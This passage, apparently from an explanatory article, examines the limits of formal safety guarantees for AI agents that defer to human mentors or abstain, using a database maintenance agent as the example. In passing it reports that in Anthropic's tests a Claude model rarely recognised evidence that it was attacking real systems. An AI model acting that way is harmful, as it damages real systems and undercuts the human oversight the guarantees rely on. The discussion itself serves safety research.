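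| Golden handcuffs | Any computable environment | Mentors who never cause the harmful event | Best mentor, from the agent's current position |
| Local generalisation | MDP with infinitely many states | A mentor with a learnable policy, and a reliable measure of similarity | Mentor, from the start |
| Abstention | Independent requests | Doing nothing costs nothing | Best choice for each request |

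Four of the five guarantees require a mentor. For the maintenance agent, this could be an experienced engineer, who only has to know one safe action, not recognise every dangerous one. Cohen and colleagues note that people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions just because they are complicated and unfamiliar. So an engineer who would never think of a strange plan can be a safe mentor even if they couldn't judge it.

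Such a mentor is less useful if the company bought the agent because it outperforms any engineer. A guarantee that the agent will do as well as the engineer doesn't cover the additional performance. Kosoy's bound does, but only if the advisor sometimes takes the best action. A person may never take an action if only a superhuman system can see its merits, and in that case ε is zero and the bound is infinite.

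A guarantee of low regret against a mentor also allows the agent to make the mentor's mistakes. Suppose an engineer has a one-in-a-million chance per step of erasing the only copy of the database. Over a million steps, the chance of losing the database is 63%. An agent that copied the engineer perfectly would run the same risk and have zero regret. Kosoy's theorem excludes such advisors by assuming that the advisor can already avoid any catastrophe, which Kosoy conceded in 2017 is unrealistic for people. Handovers make the assumption even harder to meet, because the engineer may have to take over in a situation that the agent created and that no engineer would have got into.

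The agent must also know when to ask for help. The algorithm based on local generalisation needs an exact measure of how far the current state is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. Detection is especially hard in software, where one extra space in a deletion command can turn "delete this folder" into "delete everything". In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 rarely recognised the evidence that it was attacking real systems. An agent that overlooks such evidence won't ask for help, however good its mentor is.

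Whether doing nothing is safe depends on the job. If a coding assistant withholds a suggestion, the user loses only the help it might have given. But if a full disk would corrupt a database, a maintenance agent that abstains while the disk fills up lets the damage happen. A surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation. The abstention model excludes these cases because its requests are independent and the agent's response to one doesn't affect the next.

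The mentor guarantees all similarly assume that the mentor acts or answers within the same step, so the environment never changes while the agent waits. If the engineer takes twenty minutes to respond and the disk will be full in ten, asking for help has the same result as doing nothing. An operator can give the agent a known safe action to take while it waits, such as switching the database to read-only mode, but someone has to identify that action in advance for each kind of emergency.
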